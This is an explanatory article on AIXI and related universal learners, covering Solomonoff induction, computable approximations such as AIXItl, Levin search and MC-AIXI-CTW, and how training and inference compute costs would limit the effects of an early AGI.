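# Inefficient general learners: whether AIXI-like systems could be useful, and how computing cost limits the impact of early AGI

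## What makes a general learner inefficient?

A general learner is a method that can learn to predict or act in a very wide class of environments without being designed for any particular one. Mathematical specifications of such methods go back to the 1960s, but following them exactly would take more computation than exists. The extreme case is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which no computer can run exactly. We can also imagine milder cases, such as a finished program that could learn anything a person can but needed a planet's worth of computers to do it. How useful would such a program be?

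A slow general learner could be said to solve nearly everything, because a working program settles what to compute and the remaining job is to compute it faster. Chips improve every year and programmers find shortcuts. But finding those shortcuts may be most of the problem, in which case the slow program solves nearly nothing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group largely from Google DeepMind, points out that adding computation to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and attributes the breakthroughs to more efficient search.

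The first human-level AI might not be cheap to run. It therefore matters whether a very costly general learner could be useful, and for what, and how long the cost of running an early human-level AI would limit its effects on the world. Such a system might be worth the expense for a few problems without changing ordinary life for years.

### Agents, hypotheses and operations

In the theory's terms, a program that runs the heating and vents of a greenhouse is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything it deals with, including the air, the plants, the weather and the vents themselves. A reward is a number that arrives with the observations and carries partial information about the task. In this example, the reward is 1 for each hour in which the temperature stays between 18 and 24 degrees, and 0 for any other hour. Genewein and colleagues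 count the rule that hands out rewards as part of the environment, so an agent in an unknown environment has to learn what earns reward as well as how the world responds.

A hypothesis is a guess about how the environment works, for instance that opening the vent reliably cools the air, or that the vent sticks on cold mornings. A prior is the set of weights the agent gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence, say 0.8 for the reliable vent and 0.2 for the sticking one. One cold morning, the agent opens the vent and the temperature does not fall. Suppose the chance of this is 5% if the vent is reliable and 90% if it sticks. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching chance, which gives 0.04 and 0.18, and rescales the results to add up to one. The sticking-vent hypothesis now has a weight of about 0.82.

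A learner's generality comes from the size of its class of hypotheses, so a controller with only two hypotheses is not a general learner. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) characterises intelligence as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. His ideal agent follows Epicurus in keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence, and Ockham in preferring simple ones. To express that preference, Hutter adopted a prior from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, that gives simple environments more weight. When the class contains every environment that a computer could simulate, the agent can in principle cope with an enormous variety of worlds. A class that large also requires a great deal of computation, because the agent has to work out what each hypothesis predicts.

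Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on two numbers that may have fractional parts, such as 21.5 + 19.8. Averaging a day's 24 hourly temperatures takes 23 additions and one division, or 24 FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

### Few data or little computation

A learner can waste data or computation. Sample efficiency measures how little data it needs to reach a given performance, and compute efficiency measures how little computation it needs. A learner can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other, as a small example shows.

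The string 0110100110010110 looks irregular but follows a short rule. Each digit is 1 if its position, counted from zero and written in binary, contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a learner must predict the sequence this rule generates, one digit at a time, out to the billionth place.

One learner tries every program of up to 40 bits in some terse programming language, about 2.2 trillion programs in all. We assume that the rule just given fits into 40 bits in this language. For each digit, the learner runs every remaining program for at most 1,000 steps and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. It then sees the true digit and discards the programs that got it wrong, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs. Since the learner starts with fewer than 2⁴¹ programs and never discards the correct one, it makes at most 40 mistakes in a billion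 digits. However, predicting the first digit alone takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps of computation.

The other learner is a lookup table. It stores each digit under its position and looks up any stored digit in one step, so it uses negligible computation. For a new position it can only guess, so it gets about half a billion digits wrong on its first pass through the string. The program-searcher is very sample-efficient but very compute-inefficient, and the table is the opposite.

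The rate at which the searcher's computation grows matters more here than the amount. Each extra bit of program length allows at most one more mistake but doubles the number of programs to run, so a computer a million times faster would let the searcher handle programs only 20 bits longer. If a learner instead used a million times more computation than necessary on every problem, the same computer would fully make up for the waste. Much of the disagreement about a program that needs "a planet's worth of computers" is about which of these two kinds of inefficiency it has, since the description fits both.

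AIXI is the same kind of learner as the searcher. Genewein and colleagues explain that its prediction method makes the fewest mistakes of any, on average over all computable environments with simpler ones weighted more, so in that sense no learner uses data more efficiently. They add that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

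### Paying once and paying every time

The searcher does most of its computation at the start. Once only correct programs are left, it needs to run just one of them, which takes at most 1,000 steps for each further digit. Anyone can copy that program and run it without repeating the search, so a learner that needs a lot of computation can produce a program that needs very little.

AI developers describe this division as one between training compute, which they use once to produce a model, and inference compute, which they use each time the model runs on a task. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a chatbot uses more computation with every question. Developers can partly choose how to divide computation between the two, by training a larger model that stores more of the answers or letting a smaller one search longer on each question. AIXI has no comparable phase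 that needs less computation, because by definition it updates its hypotheses and plans afresh with each observation.

The distinction determines how a high computing cost would affect the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Among the term's many definitions, Genewein and colleagues use it for a system about as intelligent as a single human, and more concretely for one that performs at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already surpass people in many respects but are not general enough to qualify, so the first AGI by this definition would already be superhuman at many tasks. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a system that needed a whole data centre to match one median human would still qualify.

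Training compute affects when such a system exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the first AGI takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, about 200 times the largest known training run. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown around fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over three years. Until then, nobody could use an AGI at any price. Once the model is trained, running more copies of it adds nothing to the training cost.

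The compute needed for inference need not delay the first AGI, but it limits how many copies can run, how fast they run and which tasks are worth the expense. If a single copy needed 1,000 chips at $34,000 each, its owner would have $34 million of hardware tied up in one worker of median ability, and would save it for unusually valuable work. Inference compute already limits the use of AI to some extent. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates the world's inference capacity and finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

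An AGI that was expensive to train but cheap to run would arrive late and then spread rapidly. If it were cheap to train but expensive to run, it would arrive early but change rather little at first.

### How much computing there is

A planet's worth of computers can be roughly quantified for AI chips. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second (about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that developers now use widely for inference. The chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and an AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven.

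The largest publicly known training run is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have quite possibly taken place without a public estimate. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects by extrapolation that around 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The stock had tripled within that year. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset span a factor of about two, and the dataset covers only the five largest AI chip designers.

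Figures for 2026 are rougher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's July data, that about 60 giant data centres, finished or under construction, total 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed total. Taken at face value, this implies a world total of 44 million. Growth at the latest measured rate, 2.6 times a year, would have raised the total from 20 million to about 35 million by the end of July. A reasonable guess for mid-2026 is between 35 and 44 million, or 7 to 9 × 10²² FLOP/s.

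The table compares the training run with the hardware. Real runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, so the times in the last column are lower bounds.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8,000 years |
| Largest known data centre (Colossus 2, Memphis) | 1.5 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| World stock sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 4 × 10²² | 3.5 hours |

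The largest training runs are feasible because they use only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, as the gap between the top and bottom rows of the last column shows. All the world's AI chips could in principle repeat Grok 4's training several times a day, but most of them are being used for other work.

FLOP/s is an imperfect measure of hardware performance, particularly for inference, which also depends on the speed of memory and of the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Projections of the number of running AI systems based on FLOP/s alone may therefore be considerably too low within a few years.

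No such correction would make the learner that tries every program practical. Suppose each of its steps takes one FLOP, which understates the compute needed because a chip needs several operations to carry out one step of an arbitrary program. With programs of up to 40 bits, a single H100 then takes about a second to process the first digit. With programs of up to 80 bits, the same pass takes 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the training compute of Grok 4. Running only this pass for a year, the world's entire stock of AI chips, at the mid-2026 estimate, could handle programs of up to about 90 bits, the length of eleven characters of ordinary text.

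## How much computation would AIXI need?

No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers have designed related methods that a computer could run in principle. However, the computation each method needs includes a term that grows exponentially. If such a method has to try every program of a given length, the world's AI chips could try all 50-bit programs in microseconds but would need centuries to try all 100-bit programs.

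AIXI combines a method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, with a method of planning. Theorists have proved much stronger results about Solomonoff induction than about AIXI as a whole.

### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's prior assumes a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Imagine that the machine reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

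M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum is over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. The sum includes this program, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

The method calculates the probability that the digit after x is a 1 by dividing M(x1), the prior probability of x followed by a 1, by M(x). This is Bayes' rule, as in the greenhouse example, with every possible program as a hypothesis. Programs that contradict the data get zero weight, and the others keep their relative weights.

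The limit on the program-searcher's mistakes also applies to this method. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sequence's probability, so the probability never falls below 2^(−K). Each wrong guess at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so the method makes at most K mistakes.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences with a random element. If μ is the true probability distribution and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K(μ) over an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also bounds the number of wrong guesses. For example, suppose a rule and its noise together take 40 bits to describe, and the noise flips one digit in ten. Someone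 who knew the rule would still mispredict about 100,000 of the first million digits, and Solomonoff's method would mispredict at most about 3,400 more.

These bounds limit the number of mistakes but don't account for computing time. Hutter illustrates the difference with an encrypted message. The rule for recovering the message from the public key is short, so an ideal learner needs very little data to find it, but applying the rule means factoring an enormous number, which is extremely slow.

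### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the same prior to environments that respond to what the agent does. In each cycle k it chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The last cycle is m. The simplest version of the formula, from Hutter, fits on one line. Curly brackets show what each max or Σ ranges over:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

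The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. The last sum includes only programs that output exactly o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when the universal machine U runs them with the actions a₁…aₘ as input. This sequence covers the past as well as the imagined future, so the sum excludes every program that contradicts the agent's experience. The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end.

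Further left, each Σ sums over the environment's possible responses, and each max picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see the response to one action before it chooses the next. This procedure is called an expectimax search. The arg max gives the action with the highest value, which AIXI then takes.

As a toy case, suppose the environment is a machine with two buttons, the agent presses one button per cycle, and only three programs could describe the machine.

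| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead machine | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 2 | 0 |
| Both buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 2 | 5 |

If the agent has one cycle left, the left button is better. It gives a reward of 2 with probability 3/7, for an expected reward of 0.86, while the right button gives 5 with probability 1/7, for 0.71.

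With two cycles the choice changes. If the agent presses left and receives 2, its best plan is to press left again, so starting with left is worth 3/7 × 4, or about 1.71. If it presses right, it receives 5 with probability 1/7 and can then collect another 5, which contributes 10/7. Otherwise it receives nothing, and the both-buttons program is ruled out. The shares of the other two programs become 2/3 and 1/3, and pressing left next has an expected reward of 2/3. This contributes 6/7 × 2/3, or 4/7, so starting with right is worth 2 in total. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It presses right, the less promising button, only because the information is useful in the second cycle.

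Planning takes a lot of computation even before we count the hypotheses. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) points out that the number of futures to examine grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. With 4 actions and 16 possible responses, each cycle multiplies the futures by 64, so looking 20 cycles ahead means examining about 1.3 × 10³⁶ futures. At one operation per future, the world's AI chips would take over 400,000 years to choose one action.

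### What AIXI's optimality means

According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, though another agent may do better in a particular one.

A stronger guarantee is impossible. In one possible world, pressing left in the first cycle brings the maximum reward forever and pressing right brings nothing forever, while in another the buttons have the opposite effects. An agent that does perfectly in one world fails completely in the other, whatever it learns later. Pure prediction has no such trap, because a wrong guess doesn't change the sequence. Because AIXI's actions do affect what it observes, its predictions are certain to become accurate only for the actions it takes.

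The average also depends on the universal machine that defines program length. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because one universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee for AIXI.

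Their most striking example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable rule of behaviour, however poor, one can define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives this hell environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture the remaining 1%. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

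An agent with this prior that follows the rule never sees evidence against hell, since the two parts of the prior predict the same observations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects less than 0.01 from deviating. It therefore obeys the rule as long as it expects at least 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter apply this to a rule that predicts only every third digit correctly. An AIXI agent with the matching prior would follow that rule and do worse than random guessing.

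Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime. In effect, every program on the chosen machine begins by scrambling the agent's actions. All actions look equally good when averaged over every possible scrambling, so anything the agent does counts as optimal. They also showed that every possible agent has Pareto optimality, a weaker property often cited in AIXI's favour. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

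Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind such priors unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine would not rule out these priors. In the 99% example, the translator from the ordinary machine's programs to the bad machine's needs only 7 bits, and the one in the other direction is short if the rule of behaviour is simple. The result shows that the proof of optimality cannot by itself guarantee sensible behaviour, but it leaves open whether AIXI would do badly with an ordinary prior.

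More exploration would help, because the agent would sometimes test whether deviating really leads to hell. But each test would require it to take an action that it expects to be disastrous.

### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) exactly requires a complete list of the programs whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others run forever without printing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but no procedure can calculate how much weight is still missing.

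A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, consider this the minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, because an ideal that failed it would be "useless to guide practical research". They proved that AIXI fails it, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value and no finite computation can establish such a tie. Another reason is that the usual definition of value for an unlimited future assumes the agent survives forever.

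Leike and Hutter remedied both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, but this is a weak guarantee because it sets no limit on how long the answers take to settle. Hutter had already described such convergence as extremely slow.

### Versions that a computer could run

Putting a limit on program length or running time makes universal search computable. The simplest example is Levin search, which suits problems whose answers are easy to check. To find the factors of a large number, it runs all programs side by side, multiplies whatever factors they propose and stops when the product is right. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that a program of ℓ bits receives a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, so the search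 takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as that program would take to find and check an answer. If a 20-bit program can do this in one second, Levin search on the same computer needs up to 12 days. If the shortest adequate program has 50 bits and also takes one second, the search may need 36 million years.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of the whole agent, which limits computing time per cycle to t and program length to l. It searches through complete agents instead of models of the environment. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Programs with inflated estimates would otherwise always determine the action, so AIXItl admits only programs that it has formally proved never overestimate. It looks for these proofs once, at the start, by generating every string of a chosen length and checking whether it is a valid proof. In each cycle it then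 runs every admitted program for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl's computation time per cycle is about t × 2^l. It does at least as well as any agent within the same limits, as measured by the reward that each agent can prove it will get. AIXItl would therefore ignore an agent that acts very well but can't prove anything about its future reward. The search for proofs also takes far more computation than any realistic number of cycles, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs. Bad priors remain a problem too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

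Could a universal method avoid the factor of 2^ℓ? For problems with a precise mathematical specification, Hutter found one that does. His algorithm runs three processes at once:

- One process takes 10% of the computing time and works through all possible proofs. It looks for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
- Another 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
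- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest time limit found so far.

The total time is at most 5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c, where t(x) is the time limit of the best such program on input x, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that don't depend on x. For long inputs, the algorithm takes only about five times as long as the best program that anyone could prove correct, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

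The difficulty is c, which is roughly 80 × L² × 2^L steps for a proof of L bits. A 1,000-bit proof, about as long as 125 characters of text, already makes c about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The algorithm adds this exponential term to the running time instead of multiplying by it, but each run must still get through those steps before the fast program takes over.

Another approach is to change the prior. Solomonoff's prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so it can give great weight to short programs that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. The speed prior penalises such programs. It comes from *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which proposes that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Doubling a program's running time then reduces its weight about as much as adding one bit to its length. *The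 New AI* summarises the change as basing the prior on the fastest description of an object instead of the shortest.

The speed prior is computable, but it takes a lot of computation. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyzes a variant that predicts well whenever a reasonably fast program can estimate the true probabilities. Computing this variant takes doubly exponential time in general. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) reaches about 10⁷⁷ at n = 8. Even when a fast program generates the sequence, prediction takes exponential time.

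### When a constant is fatal

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how their running time grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. This works well for ordinary algorithms, whose constants are small. By this standard, Levin search is as good as the best program for a problem, because the factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the input.

Suppose a 200-bit program can process n items in n steps. Levin search then takes up to 2²⁰⁰ × n steps. A known method that takes n³ steps is asymptotically slower, but it is faster for every input of fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) items, and no one will ever have that many. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* compares this to a 100-metre race, in which the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, and adds that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ are meaningless in our universe.

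The factor 2^ℓ counts as a constant because it does not depend on the input, but it grows exponentially with the length of the program that the search has to find. For many problems, finding that program is the hard part.

The table shows how long the world's AI chips would take to test every program of a given length. It assumes a combined speed of 9 × 10²² FLOP/s, the upper estimate for mid-2026. One column allows 1,000 operations per program, and the other allows one second on an H100 chip, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

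| Program length | Number of programs | Time at 1,000 operations each | Time at one H100-second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 microseconds | 10 months |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 450 years | 9 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 6 × 10³² years | 10⁴⁵ years |

Two hundred bits is 25 characters of ordinary text. Nobody knows how short a program for a capable general learner could be, but each character added to the program multiplies the computation needed by 256.

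If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a year-long search could handle programs about 1.4 bits longer each year. At 1,000 operations per program, the search would reach 200-bit programs in about 80 years, but it would run out of energy long before then.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose that testing a program erased just one bit, far less than any real computer erases. Testing all 200-bit programs would then take 4.6 × 10³⁹ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for about 380,000 years. Testing all 100-bit programs would take only about 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

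These figures depend on the type of computer. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would reduce the minimum energy a hundredfold, to 3,800 years of sunlight, not counting the energy used for cooling. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this minimum, but it would still need to go through 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ programs.

### A guide to design, or only a definition?

Veness and colleagues regard AIXI as a principle that defines the best behaviour if computation were unlimited, much as the minimax principle does in decision theory. Like other supporters of AIXI, they do not expect anyone to run it, but they argue that it can guide the design of practical algorithms. They built a small working agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing AIXI's learning and planning with methods that need less computation. Theorists can also revise the principle where it is unrealistic. For example, AIXI considers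 only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it cannot represent a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world.

On the other reading, AIXI defines intelligence but gives no information about which kinds of intelligence are feasible. Hutter acknowledged in 2003 that he seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but he still considered it a real achievement to reduce the problem to questions of computation.

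How much this reduction achieves depends on the task. With unlimited computation, a program could play perfect chess simply by examining every possible game. The difficulty is playing well with limited computation, and a definition of perfect play contributes almost nothing to that. For tasks such as driving a car or looking after a child, it is hard even to specify a perfect solution, and AIXI at least offers a specification. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide instructions for building a modern engine, and concede that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also suggest that large neural networks trained to predict text may be approximating the same ideal.

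The factor of 2^l reflects the computation needed for blind search, and nobody has proved that a capable general learner needs that much. We therefore think AIXI's enormous computing requirements are poor evidence that the first AGI will be expensive to run. The theory gives equally little reason to expect it to be cheap. Hutter raised the possibility that evolution's enormous search stored information in our genes that guides human reasoning, and that no simple formula contains this information. If so, the designers of an efficient general learner would have to get it from somewhere else.

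## What have programs built directly on AIXI achieved?

The best-known program derived from AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues built in 2010. On a single workstation, it learned to navigate small mazes and play simple games almost perfectly without being told the rules. It also learned to play a version of Pac-Man, but made obvious mistakes. Later programs of this type have handled more complicated environments, mostly by using features that people designed for them.

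MC-AIXI-CTW predicts with context tree weighting (CTW) and plans with Monte Carlo search, which uses random sampling. Each method makes the program less general than AIXI.

### Prediction with a short memory

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the set of all programs with a much simpler kind of model, the prediction suffix tree, which considers only the most recent bits of the agent's history. For example, a tree might distinguish three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 1 and then 0, or the last two bits were both 0. For each case, it counts how often the next bit was 0 and how often it was 1. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another 1 as (b + ½) / (a + b + 1), so one zero and three ones give 0.7.

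The agent isn't given the right tree for its environment, so it takes a weighted average of the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth D, where D is the largest number of recent bits a tree can use. As in Solomonoff induction, simpler trees start with more weight. For D = 2 there are five trees. The tree that ignores the history starts with a weight of 1/2, and the other four start with 1/8 each.

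The agent learns by changing these weights. Suppose D = 1, so there is one tree without memory and one that uses the last bit, each with a weight of 1/2. The agent observes 01010, where the first 0 only provides context. The tree without memory gives the other four bits a probability of 0.023, and the one-bit tree gives them 0.14, six times as much. The one-bit tree's weight therefore rises to 6/7, and the mixture predicts that the next bit is 1 with a probability of 0.79.

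The number of trees grows extremely fast with D, from 677 for D = 4 to about 210 billion for D = 6. For D = 96, the setting in most of the experiments, the number has more than 10²⁸ digits. CTW can still calculate the exact average in about D steps per bit because the trees share branches. It calculates each branch's contribution once and uses it for every tree that contains the branch. The amount of computation per cycle doesn't grow with experience, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

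The trees can represent any environment in which the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent bits. They can't represent a door that opens only if the agent picked up a key long ago, unless the recent bits still show that it has the key. This memory can be very short in practice. One cycle of Pac-Man takes up 26 bits, so a 96-bit memory covers fewer than four moves.

### Planning by sampling

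MC-AIXI-CTW examines only a random sample of the possible futures, using a method similar to the one that had recently improved computer programs for the board game Go. Before each action, it runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, each with four steps:

1. It follows a path through the futures it has already simulated. It picks actions that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and draws the environment's responses at random from the CTW model.
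2. On reaching a new situation, it adds the situation to its search tree.
3. It continues with random actions until it has looked a fixed number of cycles ahead.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for each action on the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. With enough simulations, these averages converge to the values that exhaustive planning would find with the same model and horizon.

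In the experiments, the agent planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. It therefore explores less well than AIXI, which has no such limit, because it seeks information only if the information is useful within that time. Veness and colleagues found that planning far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does would take too much computation, so they made the agent choose random actions some of the time. In the poker experiment, it acted randomly about 99% of the time at first and 36% of the time after 10,000 cycles.

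### Mazes, tigers and poker

The researchers tested the agent on eight problems small enough for the best possible strategy to be known. It started each one without knowing the rules or what its observations meant. The table shows how much experience and search it needed to perform optimally or nearly so.

| Problem | Main difficulty | Experience (cycles) | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
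|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | All four cells look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Some places look the same | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| 4 × 4 grid | All 16 cells look the same | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tiger | Information is unreliable | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | Actions must come in the right order | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | There are thousands of positions | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
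| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent is only slightly predictable | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold and −100 for opening the one with the tiger. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, it can be 97% sure, and the expected reward of opening a door rises to 6.7. In Extended Tiger, the agent also has to stand up before opening a door, but listening works only while it is sitting.

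The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays randomly, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. A good strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper, which is certain to win. This strategy averages a reward of 0.25 per round, and the agent achieved that average. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 and takes at least three moves, so no strategy can average more than 0.67 per move. The agent averaged 0.60 against an opponent that moved randomly. Veness, Ng and colleagues tested an earlier version in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) and found that the main difficulty in tic-tac-toe was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lose the game immediately.

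Kuhn poker is a two-player game with only three cards, but it rewards bluffing. Against an opponent that plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy, the player who acts second can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average. The agent reached this level, to within rounding, but needed five million rounds, which would take nine and a half years of continuous play at one round a minute.

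These results are better evidence of learning than of planning. The researchers tried replacing the tree search with a much simpler planner, which averages random simulations for each possible first action. The agent then did as well or almost as well on six of the eight problems. It did somewhat worse at rock-paper-scissors and failed only on Extended Tiger, where its average reward dropped from 3.97 to −0.97. The researchers concluded that an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead on most of these problems.

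The agent also matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could be run.

### Pac-Man

Pac-Man was the hardest test by far. The agent saw only part of the 17 × 17 maze. It received 16 bits per move, which showed the walls next to it, whether food or a ghost was in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy.

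The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. Its score improved with more experience and more search time. However, it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its short memory and short horizon may explain some of this. This version gave no reward for catching a ghost, so any benefit would have come later, and the agent looked only four moves ahead while learning.

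Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW can run on a workstation, but it needs far more experience to learn, including millions of rounds for a three-card game. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it would need "prohibitive amounts of experience" in environments that only a large tree can predict, and that it could not realistically handle real-world images or sound.

### Searching for programs that solve the Towers of Hanoi

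The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took a different approach in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. His program, OOPS, is based on Levin search, which starts from nothing on each new problem. OOPS instead stores every successful program and can reuse it. It spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half trying new programs, which can copy old code or make particular instructions more likely.

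Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves is therefore hopeless for large n, but a very short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

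OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks in a week of computing on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general recursive program for this in about a third of a day. About three days later, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and used it to solve every case up to 30 disks.

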